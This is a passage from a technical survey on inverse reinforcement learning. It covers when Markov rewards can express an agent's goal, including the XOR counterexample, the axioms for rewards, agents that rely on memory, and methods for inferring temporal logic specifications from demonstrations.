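The proof uses two environments with the same three states. From s₀, the agent moves to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In the first environment, a₁ then keeps the agent where it is and a₂ moves it between s₁ and s₂. In the second, the two actions swap effects. The task in both is to take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In the first environment, this brings the agent to s₁ and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for s₁ and −1 for s₂ realises the task. In the second, the same choices bring the agent to s₂ and keep it there, which requires the opposite reward, so no single reward on states realises the task in both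 environments.

An investigator who used only one environment would fit the agent's choices perfectly, but would conclude from the first that the agent likes s₁ and from the second that it likes s₂. If the investigator pooled equal numbers of choices from both environments under the Boltzmann model, the best-fitting reward would make the two states equally attractive, and the agent would appear to choose at random.

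The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Ramachandran and Amir used such rewards in their Bayesian IRL experiments, so the restriction isn't artificial. In this example, however, a reward of 1 for each prescribed action realises the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions and next states, but they don't give one. When the environments share their states and actions, the linear program can check any particular case, because it can include the constraints from all the environments.

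### Several aims, risk, and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that people often have, unlike XOR. They define a task as an ordering of all policies, including stochastic ones. They reject the simpler definition of a task as one desired policy, partly because a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

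Suppose an agent has several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ and some rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward orders policies the same way as the rule, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does too. A Markov reward therefore can't express any rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum with fixed weights. The table lists four such rules and the special cases in which a Markov reward can express them.

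| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a Markov reward suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the expected total of R₁, with R₂ breaking ties, and so on | Only one of the rewards makes a difference to the ranking |
| Worst case | By the lowest of the expected totals | The same reward has the lowest total under every policy |
| Thresholds | By how many of the totals reach a set level | All policies reach the same thresholds |
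| Constraint | By the total of R₂, once the total of R₁ reaches a level c | R₁ and R₂ rank policies alike, no policy exceeds c, or every policy reaches c |

A weighted sum of rewards can't reproduce the worst-case rule, which ranks policies by their lowest total. Suppose one policy earns totals of 4 and 0 on two rewards, and another earns 0 and 4. A randomised policy can match the average of their visits, so it earns 2 and 2. The worst-case rule ranks this third policy first, because its minimum is 2 and the others' is 0. Under any weighted sum, the third policy scores exactly halfway between the other two, so it can't beat both.

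Whether a Markov reward can express the lexicographic rule depends on which policies it has to rank. An agent following this rule might refuse any extra chance of a collision, however small, for any gain in speed. Under a weighted sum with a huge weight on collisions, an agent would still accept an extra chance if it were small enough. But a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in collisions among them, and a large enough weight ranks them all correctly. The rule becomes inexpressible when the ranking includes random policies, whose collision rates can differ by arbitrarily little. For predicting an agent that acts deterministically in one known environment, the large weight may work just as well as the rule.

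Risk aversion causes a different problem. An agent might prefer a sure total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, one that grows more slowly as the total rises. With a square root, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no second Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of the first reward's return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, each return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. This rules out all the standard risk-averse utility functions.

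Consider an agent that collects coins worth 1 each and values the square root of its total. The first coin adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41. Discounting aside, a Markov reward must give the same value to the same step, whether the agent is collecting its first coin or its second. A Markov reward can sometimes express such a goal when we consider only the trajectories that a particular environment allows. In a tree-shaped environment, for example, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines what the agent has collected.

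The third class in Skalse and Abate's paper is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do and not just what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can satisfy this without ever going back, provided it always could. A modal reward therefore depends on the transition function as well as on the state and action. In any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can reproduce the ordering of policies, since a designer could identify the states that are traps and penalise them. But unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition function is only nominal, no single Markov reward reproduces the ordering in every environment.

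Suppose a cleaning robot with this goal stays out of a cellar because the door locks behind anyone who enters. An investigator who watches it in that building can explain its behaviour perfectly with a penalty on the cellar. If someone props the door open, the robot will go in to clean, while the inferred reward predicts that it will stay out. In a new building with a trap somewhere else, the robot would avoid the trap, while the inferred reward would predict that it goes in.

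Skalse and Abate point out that most algorithms that learn rewards from data fit a single Markov reward, which their results show is misspecified in many situations. They leave open how much harm the misspecification does. For example, nobody has yet bounded how badly the best Markov approximation to a worst-case objective can perform.

### Five axioms

These examples don't give a general test for whether a Markov reward can express a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, provide one. They describe a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over probability distributions on histories. The observations may be the agent's own or those of an outside designer. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

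- **Completeness.** Given any two distributions A and B, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a lottery between A and some C is better than a lottery between B and C with the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

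A preference relation satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on histories whose expected value ranks the distributions correctly. The reward for taking step t after history h can then be the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). But this reward may depend on the whole history.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Bowling and colleagues state it in terms of lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose utilities. Translated into utilities, with t·A for step t followed by A, it requires

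u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the difference between their utilities by a factor that depends only on that step. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, this gives u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of the step alone. This is the usual formula for a discounted return, and any return of this form also satisfies the axiom. A Markov reward can therefore express a goal exactly when all five axioms hold.

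This theorem allows the discount factor to vary from step to step. Most IRL methods assume one fixed γ, so they can express even fewer goals.

The fifth axiom means that adding the same first step to two options can weaken a preference between them but never reverse it. The XOR task breaks this rule because the better action in s₁ is whichever of a₁ and a₂ the agent did not take in s₀. The corridor robot's goal of charging while dry also breaks it, because passing through a puddle first reverses the preference between the two routes.

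If only the fifth axiom fails, a utility function on histories still exists, and a reward with enough memory can express the goal. The corridor robot and the coin collector with the square root are both examples. If any of the first four axioms fails, no amount of memory is enough.

Lexicographic goals violate continuity. If safety comes strictly before speed, even the slimmest chance of a gain in safety outweighs a gain in speed, so there are no odds at which the agent is indifferent between the two.

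Constraints on expected totals violate independence. Suppose an agent maximises its earnings subject to an expected fuel balance of at least zero. Option A earns 1 with a balance of 0, and option B earns 3 with a balance of −1. The agent prefers A because B breaks the constraint. Option C earns nothing but leaves a balance of 1. An even lottery between A and C earns 0.5 on average with an expected balance of 0.5, and one between B and C earns 1.5 with an expected balance of 0. Both lotteries satisfy the constraint, so the agent prefers the one with B, reversing its preference between A and B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with four possible histories.

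Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that maximises its average total minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. If the penalty is heavy enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. This requires memory, and they attribute the problem to the fifth axiom. Adding the first amount to the state fixes this example, but a variance penalty can also violate independence. With a penalty of four times the variance, a sure 1 is better than a sure 0, so independence requires an even lottery between 1 and 0 to be better than a sure 0 too. But the lottery scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 scored by a sure 0.

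Some goals fail before the axioms apply, because they aren't preferences over histories. Abel and colleagues also give an example in which the task favours one policy over another, although the two differ only in a state that neither reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so a preference over histories can't distinguish them. Modal tasks don't fit either, because Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment, and a history doesn't record what else the agent could have done.

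### Should a goal have to satisfy the axioms?

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues against taking for granted that an agent must satisfy the axioms to have a coherent goal that could be inferred. It mainly questions completeness, suggesting, after the philosopher Ruth Chang, that values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable, at least without some context, just as a stick isn't greater than a billiard ball unless one specifies length or mass. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. A slight improvement to one option would decide the matter for an indifferent agent, but it might leave an agent that can't compare them no closer to a decision.

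An IRL method cannot represent the difference between indifference and incomparability. Every candidate reward gives each option a number, so if an agent picks two options about equally often, the method infers that it is indifferent between them. The investigator could test whether the options are instead incomparable by improving one slightly and seeing whether the agent's choices shift, but only if they have considered that possibility.

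Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also object to independence, citing the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too.

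Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of this kind by saying that people may hold goals that satisfy the axioms and still pursue them irrationally. That defends the reward hypothesis but does little to help an investigator who can observe only behaviour. A trained agent that chose as people do in the Allais problem might have a goal that no reward expresses, or an ordinary goal that it pursues with systematic mistakes. Training an agent on a reward doesn't guarantee that the goal it acquires will satisfy the axioms.

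Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat choosing how to express a goal as choosing a language. A reward function is syntax, and its meaning is the ordering of policies it produces. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different rewards mean the same thing if they order policies in the same way, much as an active sentence and its passive version can describe the same event. Markov rewards are one such language, and Abel and Ho class several others as more expressive, including risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic objectives, temporal logic, and programs that compute rewards. However, Markov rewards work with dynamic programming, which finds optimal policies with comparatively little computation. This helps IRL methods, which have to compute many optimal policies.

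A reward orders all policies, but a trained agent displays only one, so an investigator may find it hard to notice that a reward language cannot express the agent's goal. Any single deterministic policy, including either of the two acceptable policies in the XOR task, is optimal under some Markov reward.

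## Can a Markov reward still fit the behaviour of a single agent?

A Markov reward that makes a single deterministic policy optimal is easy to construct if the policy is stationary, meaning it has no memory and doesn't change over time.

### A reward that copies the policy

For a policy π, let

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

No run can earn more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and an agent earns that much only by taking π's action at every step. So π is optimal, and any policy that differs from it in a state the agent reaches is worse.

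Skalse and Abate use a version that gives 0 for π's action and −1 for any other, instead of 1 and 0. The two versions are equivalent if runs last forever, but Skalse and Abate's is safer if the agent can end a run. In the corridor, the run ends at the charger. With rewards of 1 and 0, a robot next to the charger would earn 1 by stepping onto it, but 4.74 by stepping away and back forever (with γ = 0.9). With rewards of 0 and −1, it has nothing to gain by stalling.

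A hypothesis space that lacks an agent's goal can still contain a reward that fits its behaviour perfectly. Suppose an agent's task is to pick any direction and keep moving in it, and the agent has settled on left. No Markov reward expresses that task, but a reward for moving left makes the agent's policy optimal. With two actions and β = 10, the Boltzmann model under this reward gives every observed move a probability of 0.99995, so the investigator sees no misfit.

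Stricter standards of fit don't exclude the copying reward either. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. An investigator might therefore discard such rewards by requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one. But *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) notes that a deterministic policy is the only optimal policy under its copying reward.

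The copying reward is nevertheless a poor account of a goal, because it only restates the policy. It predicts nothing in states where the investigator hasn't seen the agent act. In the other states, it predicts the same action no matter how the environment changes. Copying π is always possible and incurs no penalty, so under the second version V* is zero in every state and Q*(s, a) equals R(s, a), which doesn't depend on the transition function.

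Suppose a dry robot turns right at J because its goal is to reach the charger, and someone then walls off the corridor to the right of J. A reward for reaching the charger predicts that the robot will take the longer route to the left, while the copying reward predicts that it will push against the wall forever.

For agents that choose with Boltzmann noise, a subtler copy replaces the true reward with A(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. At J this gives 0 for right and 5.90 − 7.29 = −1.39 for left. In the original corridor, the new reward yields the same action probabilities as the old one, including 0.80 for turning right when β = 1, and it still yields 0.80 after the wall goes up. It is the true reward with potential shaping, using V* as the potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022)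 proves that a Boltzmann policy leaves potential shaping undetermined, so no amount of data from the original corridor can separate the two rewards. For rewards on states and actions, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that this leaves too much undetermined, because predicting behaviour in new environments requires recovering the reward up to an added constant.

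### Rewards on states alone

An investigator can prevent this kind of copying by making the reward depend only on the state. With four states and three actions, the reward then has four free parameters instead of twelve, and an action can be attractive only because of the states it leads to.

Some policies then have no good explanation. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives an exact test for agents that take every action with some probability. It comes from comparing two actions a and b in the same state. Both receive the same R(s), which cancels, leaving

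ln π(a | s) − ln π(b | s) = βγ Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, b)] V(s′), summed over s′.

A state-only reward can reproduce the policy exactly when some set of values V satisfies all these equations at once.

A reward that depends only on the state cannot explain an agent that circles a ring of eight squares clockwise without ever stopping. For clockwise to be the better direction at square 2, the value of square 3, V(3), must exceed V(1). At squares 4, 6 and 8, V(5) must exceed V(3), V(7) must exceed V(5), and V(1) must exceed V(7), so V(1) would have to exceed itself. A state-only reward can at best make both directions equally good, in which case the Boltzmann model gives each move a probability of 0.5. A reward of 1 for each clockwise move fits the behaviour perfectly. Here the narrower space of state-only rewards is more informative than the wider space that includes rewards for moves,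 because the misfit appears only in the narrower one.

State-only rewards also tend to transfer better. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) recommends them for predicting what an agent would do under different dynamics, and the reward for reaching the charger still predicts correctly after the wall goes up. But an agent may care about its actions themselves, for instance because some use more energy, and then a state-only space excludes its goal. The restriction also doesn't guarantee transfer. The penalty on the cellar that explained the cleaning robot's behaviour depended only on the state, yet it failed to transfer when someone propped the door open.

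### When the limit shows

The copying reward works for one stationary, deterministic policy in one environment. Markov rewards can fall short when any of these conditions is relaxed, though the problem is not always a poor fit to the behaviour.

With several environments, the copying reward fails as soon as the agent takes different actions in the same state, as the robot does when it turns left at J after the wall goes up. A reward for reaching the charger still fits the robot's behaviour, but Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no single reward on states works in every environment.

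Deliberately random behaviour is harder to recognise. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A Markov reward can make this policy optimal only by making all three moves equally good, and then always playing rock is optimal too. An investigator who assumes Boltzmann noise still gets a perfect fit, but concludes that the agent doesn't care what it plays. A better test is to offer the agent a choice between a button that plays rock and one that plays a random move. Unlike an indifferent agent, one that wants to be unpredictable has a reason to prefer the second button.

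A Markov reward can clearly fail to fit an agent's behaviour when the agent relies on memory. For example, an agent might move along a row of three cells, with a key in the left cell and a locked door in the right one. Each run starts in the middle. The agent goes left, picks up the key on entering the cell, returns through the middle and goes right to the door, where the run ends. The investigator records only which cell the agent is in. Over fifty runs, the agent visits the middle cell 100 times, going left after half of the visits and right after the other half.

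Under any Markov reward on cells and actions, the probability p of going left from the middle is the same on both visits. The average log-likelihood per visit is

½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals −0.693. The best memoryless model thus loses 0.693 nats per visit (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithms are natural), or 69 nats over the 100 visits. A model with one bit of memory, recording whether the agent has the key, can give every choice a probability close to 1 and lose almost nothing. The data favour it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

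The size of the loss depends on how evenly the two actions occur. If the agent left the middle cell leftwards on nine visits in ten, the best memoryless model would lose only 0.325 nats per visit, so a rare decision that depends on memory takes more visits to detect. The investigator also needs the model with memory for comparison, because the memoryless fit alone describes an agent that likes both ends of the row equally and chooses between them at random, much like the robot at J.

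### Adding the history to the state

A common defence of Markov rewards is that one can always redefine the state. *On Training in Imagination* (2026), which studies agents with Markov rewards and dynamics, notes that the state can encode a summary of the past, such as one computed by a recurrent neural network (a network that carries an internal memory from step to step). Any dependence on earlier states and actions then becomes dependence on the current state.

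In principle, a Markov reward can represent any goal that has a utility function on histories, if the state is taken to be the entire history. But any deterministic policy, however much it remembers, is then optimal for a reward function that rewards whatever action it takes after each history. With two actions there are about a million possible action sequences of 20 steps, and the investigator would have to fit a separate number for each history. Almost none of those histories would recur, so the fitted reward function would predict very little.

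A useful state has to summarise the history, and someone has to choose the summary. In the key example, at least three different bits explain all the data perfectly. The agent's goal could be to reach the door with the key, after having been in the left cell, or after having been in the middle cell twice. The table shows the direction each goal predicts when the agent is first in the middle cell, in two new situations.

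| What the bit records | Run starts in the middle, key already in hand | Run starts in the left cell, with the key there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the key | Right | Right |
| Agent has been in the left cell | Left | Right |
| Agent has been in the middle twice | Left | Left |

All three candidates use a single bit of memory, so a preference for small memories can't decide between them. An investigator can use the two new situations to tell them apart, but only after thinking of all three. The reply therefore replaces the question of whether the reward needs memory with the question of which features of the history to include, and an investigator can omit the right feature of the history as easily as the right feature of the current state.

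Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, also raise practical objections to extending the state. They argue that the extended state is usually overcomplicated or very sparse, and that deep networks fed with stacked frames or encoded histories make the rewards hard to interpret. They instead add as little memory as possible. They look for "reward conflicts", in which the same state, action and next state come with different rewards on different occasions. They then search for a reward machine that removes every conflict, starting with two memory nodes and adding one at a time until the search succeeds.

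This works because their learner receives the reward at every step, whereas an investigator sees only actions. For the investigator, the nearest equivalent to a reward conflict is seeing the agent act differently on two visits to the same state, which noise also produces.

### How much memory trained agents use

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the past affects trained agents' choices. Researchers have measured this effect in networks trained by reinforcement learning, but did not try to infer the networks' goals.

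In *Memory Lens*, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) estimate it from behaviour alone. They measure how much information the history provides about an agent's action once the current observation is known. This quantity is zero for a memoryless policy and the same 0.693 nats for the middle cell in the key example. They prove that it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of memory values an agent needs to produce the behaviour. Since 0.693 is ln 2, the key-fetching agent must have at least two memory values.

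They applied the measure to deep Q-networks, which learn Q-values from screen images, trained on 49 Atari games. Each network received the last four frames, and the researchers recorded 10,000 games from each. How the networks used earlier frames differed sharply from game to game. But four frames are a very short memory, and a network may need an earlier frame just to tell which way a ball is moving, which doesn't imply that its goal depends on the past.

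The same caution applies to networks with longer memories. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning under Mixed Observability* (2022), a trained agent has to go to "heaven", which is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Some of its memory cells behaved differently depending on which side the agent had observed earlier. This is like the one bit in the key example, but it concerns where the goal is. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) found a similar pattern more generally in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. As recurrent networks learned Q-values, their internal states carried more information about the belief state, specifically about the variables that matter for choosing well. An agent with a plain Markov goal needs this kind of memory whenever it can't see the whole state.

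Reading an agent's memory doesn't reveal which parts of the past its goal involves. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents recurrent networks with fixed random weights and trained only the other parts. The agents could still recall inputs over hundreds of steps, and on most tasks they performed about as well as agents with fully trained memories. The random weights weren't tuned to keep what was worth remembering, so a trace of a past event in a network's memory doesn't show that the event matters to the agent.

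Irrelevant past observations can also influence what trained agents do. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version, and trained agents with seven kinds of memory. In the fully observable versions, the current screen contains everything needed to act well, and the networks had a connection that let them bypass their memory. Screens from the first two-thirds of an episode still substantially affected the Q-values in every game and with every kind of memory. Shuffling the first few observations in recorded games changed which actions the agents preferred later on.

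Such an agent's behaviour may depend on history only because its value estimates are flawed, even though the reward that trained it does not depend on history. An investigator comparing models of the agent could find that one with memory predicts it better, as in the key example, and naturally conclude that the agent's goal depends on history. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning have the same flaw.

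## How can a temporal logic specification be inferred from an agent's behaviour?

If an agent's goal may depend on the past, an investigator needs candidate goals that apply to whole trajectories. A temporal logic specification expresses such a goal compactly, as a formula that each trajectory either satisfies or violates. The investigator therefore searches over formulas instead of feature weights.

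### Formulas about trajectories

The building blocks of a formula are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is on lava". A labelling function determines from the environment's state which propositions are true. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to reason about computer programs, combines propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and adds operators for time. On a run with finitely many steps, they mean the following:

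- **next p**: there is another step, and p is true at it.
- **eventually p**: p is true now or at some later step.
- **always p**: p is true now and at every later step.
- **p until q**: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use much the same gridworld task as Topper and colleagues: recharge, never touch lava and, after getting wet, visit the towel before recharging. As a formula, this becomes

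(eventually recharge) and (always not lava) and always (if water, then (not recharge) until towel).

The last clause is slightly stricter than the English sentence, because "until" requires the robot to reach the towel at some point. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this by using operators that refer to the past. In their version, whenever the robot is recharging and has ever been in water, it must not have been in water since it last touched the towel. The two versions give different results for a robot that recharges first and steps in a puddle just before the run ends.

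| Events in order | Satisfies the "until" clause? | Satisfies the "since" clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Water, towel, recharge | Yes | Yes |
| Water, recharge | No | No |
| Towel, water, recharge | No | No |
| Recharge, water | No | Yes |

### A yes/no reward

A specification φ acts as a reward on the whole run, equal to 1 if the run satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't. It can express goals that no Markov reward on positions can. For example, if the propositions include the direction of each move, the task of always moving in the same direction can be written as "always left, or always right, or always up, or always down".

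Specifications are also easy to combine. A run satisfies "φ₁ and φ₂" when the smaller of the two rewards is 1, so success at one task can't make up for failure at the other. Numerical rewards lack this guarantee. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used IRL to learn a Markov reward for recharging while avoiding lava, then removed one charging tile from the grid. The path with the highest discounted reward then went through lava. The formula "always not lava" rules out any path through lava, whatever the layout. But if an agent does weigh lava against charging, it might take such a path, and the formula would predict its behaviour incorrectly.

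Every success counts as 1, so a specification cannot value one success more than another. It can't represent a preference for charging twice over charging once, or for arriving early. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that no yes/no reward encodes "run as fast as possible". They reply that one can often recast such a goal, for example as winning a race, which leads an agent to run fast if every step carries some risk of losing. A formula can also include a deadline, but then every run that meets it is equally good.

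The numbers 1 and 0 don't measure how much the agent cares about succeeding either. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) points out that almost any two values would give the same likelihoods, because the method adjusts the agent's assumed rationality to match its observed success rate. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) states that reward machines, which can give different rewards for different successes, are more expressive than temporal logic formulas.

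### Searching for formulas with a violation cost

Some formulas, such as "always true", fit any behaviour, just as a zero reward does. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) therefore look for formulas that the demonstrator satisfies better than an agent acting at random.

One way to infer a formula from behaviour uses a measure of how badly a run violates it, because a yes/no verdict would be the same for a robot that gets wet once and one that never leaves the water. The violation cost is the smallest discounted number of steps one must delete for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula. Suppose the formula is "always dry", the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot is wet at steps 2 and 5. Both steps must be deleted, so the violation cost is 0.9² + 0.9⁵ = 1.40.

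The search works as follows:

1. Translate a candidate formula into an automaton that reads the propositions step by step.
2. Run the automaton alongside the environment, allowing it to skip any step at a cost of 1, and compute the expected violation cost of random behaviour.
3. Compute the demonstrator's violation cost and subtract the random agent's. A lower result means a better explanation.
4. Use genetic programming to improve a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations, by swapping parts between formulas and changing parts at random.
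5. Return every formula for which no other formula found is both shorter and a better explanation.

Step 3 has two variants. The state-based score uses the states that the demonstrator visited. The action-based score estimates what the demonstrator's choices would achieve on average, so it can detect a goal that the demonstrator pursues but rarely reaches.

Kasenberg and Scheutz generated the demonstrations with a planner that minimised the violation cost of a known formula, and each test used three trajectories of ten steps. In one environment, which had a good state and a bad state, the action "try" led to the good state 1% of the time, and the planner's goal was "always good". In two of the three trajectories, the planner never reached the good state. They ran the search 20 times with each score. The search returned the right formula in all 20 runs with the action-based score, but in only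 two with the state-based score. The other 18 runs returned "always false", which no trajectory can satisfy.

However, the search kept it because it was short. In five of those runs, the search also returned "always (good now or good at the next step)", which scored about twice as well. Kasenberg and Scheutz let the user choose between simplicity and fit, so the investigator still has to decide which formula describes the agent's goal.

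The other environment had 77 states and contained a vacuum-cleaning robot with a battery. Its goal was "always ((next vacuum) until room clean)". The search generated this formula but never returned it among its best. "Always eventually room clean" was shorter and scored better. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that "always room clean" arguably describes the behaviour better than the true formula, because it is simpler and produces identical trajectories. This is partial identifiability, and the preference for short formulas breaks the tie. With the action-based score, each run took about nine hours.

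Neither test shows that the method can find a goal that requires memory. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that an ordinary reward for the good state or the clean room would have captured both tasks, and that IRL might well have found it faster.

### Filling in a template

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, a different team from the one that wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, make the search easier by fixing the form of the formula. Every candidate joins three kinds of clause:

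- **Constraints:** always p, for instance "always outside the danger zone".
- **Subtasks:** if a condition holds, eventually complete subtask w.
- **Orderings:** if a condition holds, do not complete subtask w₂ until subtask w₁ is complete.

Inferring a formula then means choosing which constraints, subtasks and orderings to include. In their table-setting task, with one possible constraint and eight objects to place, this leaves about 200 million candidate formulas, even if the orderings must form separate chains.

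The prior assigns probabilities to sets of clauses. Shah and colleagues compare three priors for the orderings: one allows a single chain containing every subtask, one allows several separate chains, and one allows branching trees. They don't model how the demonstrator chooses actions, so they need no transition function. Their likelihood instead favours formulas that are harder to satisfy. A formula with n clauses has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false clauses, only one of which satisfies the formula. Each demonstration that satisfies the formula therefore multiplies its likelihood by 2ⁿ, while each one that violates it reduces the likelihood sharply. If ten demonstrations all satisfy two formulas, and one formula has an extra clause, the likelihood favours the longer formula by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. A simpler likelihood that ignored the number of clauses did worse, because it favoured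 short formulas that described the task incompletely.

Shah and colleagues first tested this on programmed agents that visited four or five places while avoiding threats. In the two tests with five places, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable candidates. In one of these tests, the order of two of the places didn't matter, so the true formula had zero probability under the single-chain prior. Shah and colleagues knew the true formula and did not use that prior, but an investigator studying an unknown goal would not know in advance that the prior excluded it.

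They then recorded 71 demonstrations by six people setting a table. The true specification was to place the large plate, then the small plate, then the bowl, with the other required pieces in any order, and to avoid touching a centrepiece. With the prior that allows separate chains, the true formula was always among the top five. With the tree prior, the most probable formula also required the fork to come before the spoon, because participants had broken that rule in only four of the 71 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues consider extra orderings harmless because a robot that obeys them still sets the table correctly. They matter more to an investigator, because a formula with this rule predicts that the person won't place the spoon before the fork.

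The last test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises. An expert judged whether each exercise had met three objectives, and the method learned formulas to predict the verdicts. On exercises it had not seen, it scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while recurrent neural networks scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The learned formula included that condition but also required shooting down 75% of the enemy, and the two often occurred in the same exercises. The test measured how well the method learned the expert's standard of success, rather than the simulated pilots' goal.

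### Beating chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues score a specification by how much more often the demonstrator satisfies it than random actions would. Let p be the fraction of the n demonstrations that satisfy the formula, and q the probability that random actions satisfy it. The score is

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

if p is at least q, and zero otherwise. The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. With equal priors, the difference between two scores is approximately the log-odds between the formulas.

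Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy two formulas. Random actions satisfy the first formula half the time and the second 1% of the time. The formulas score 5 ln 2 ≈ 3.5 and 5 ln 100 ≈ 23.0 respectively, which favours the second, stricter formula by about 300 million to 1.

The method always selects the strictest of the formulas that the demonstrations satisfy. Given five demonstrations and no limit on the formulas, it would select "do exactly one of these five runs", which resembles the reward that copies a policy. A limited grammar can exclude such formulas, so the method depends on a restricted hypothesis space to return anything informative.

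The strictness rule also makes the search faster. If one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the investigator doesn't need to compute q for the looser one. In the experiment, the researchers gave a robot two of the task's three rules, which were to recharge and to avoid lava. Five demonstrations attributed to a human operator were meant to teach it the third, about water. The grammar gave 930 candidates for this rule. The search computed q 172 times, took about 95 seconds, and returned the correct rule, but this is a single success.

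### Allowing for bad luck

The 2017 model treats accidents in a run as if the agent could choose them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia illustrate the problem with an agent that tries to reach a charging tile but gets blown off course. Given this one failed run, the model rates the true task as less likely than random movement and either of the two alternatives they tested.

Their replacement uses maximum causal entropy, which assumes that the agent favours promising actions but can't foresee how chance events will turn out. For a history h that ends in state s, it defines

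Q(h, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(h followed by a and s′), summed over s′

V(h) = λφ(h) at the end of the run, and ln Σ exp Q(h, a), summed over actions, before the end

P(a | h) = exp(Q(h, a) − V(h)).

The parameter λ plays the role of β in the Boltzmann likelihood. The method sets λ so that the predicted success rate matches the observed rate. On the failed run, the true task is more than three times as likely under the new model as each alternative, including random movement.

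Done directly, the calculation would require a value for every possible history. With four moves and two possible outcomes for each, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, histories of ten steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid listing them by using a binary decision diagram, a compressed tree of yes/no choices that merges branches with identical futures and removes choices that no longer affect success. For example, once the robot has touched lava, the run has failed whatever it does next, so a single endpoint replaces everything that follows.

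This reduces the computing time from exponential to polynomial in the length of the run. For the full recharging task, the diagram had 577 nodes. The saving depends on the formula requiring little memory of the history, as this one does. If a formula depended on every detail of the history, few branches could be merged.

In the main experiment, an imagined demonstrator provided six runs on an 8 × 8 grid. One run failed because the robot kept slipping and had no time to dry off. This run was not labelled as a failure in the data given to the method. The table gives the log-likelihood of the six runs under each of the seven candidates, relative to random movement.

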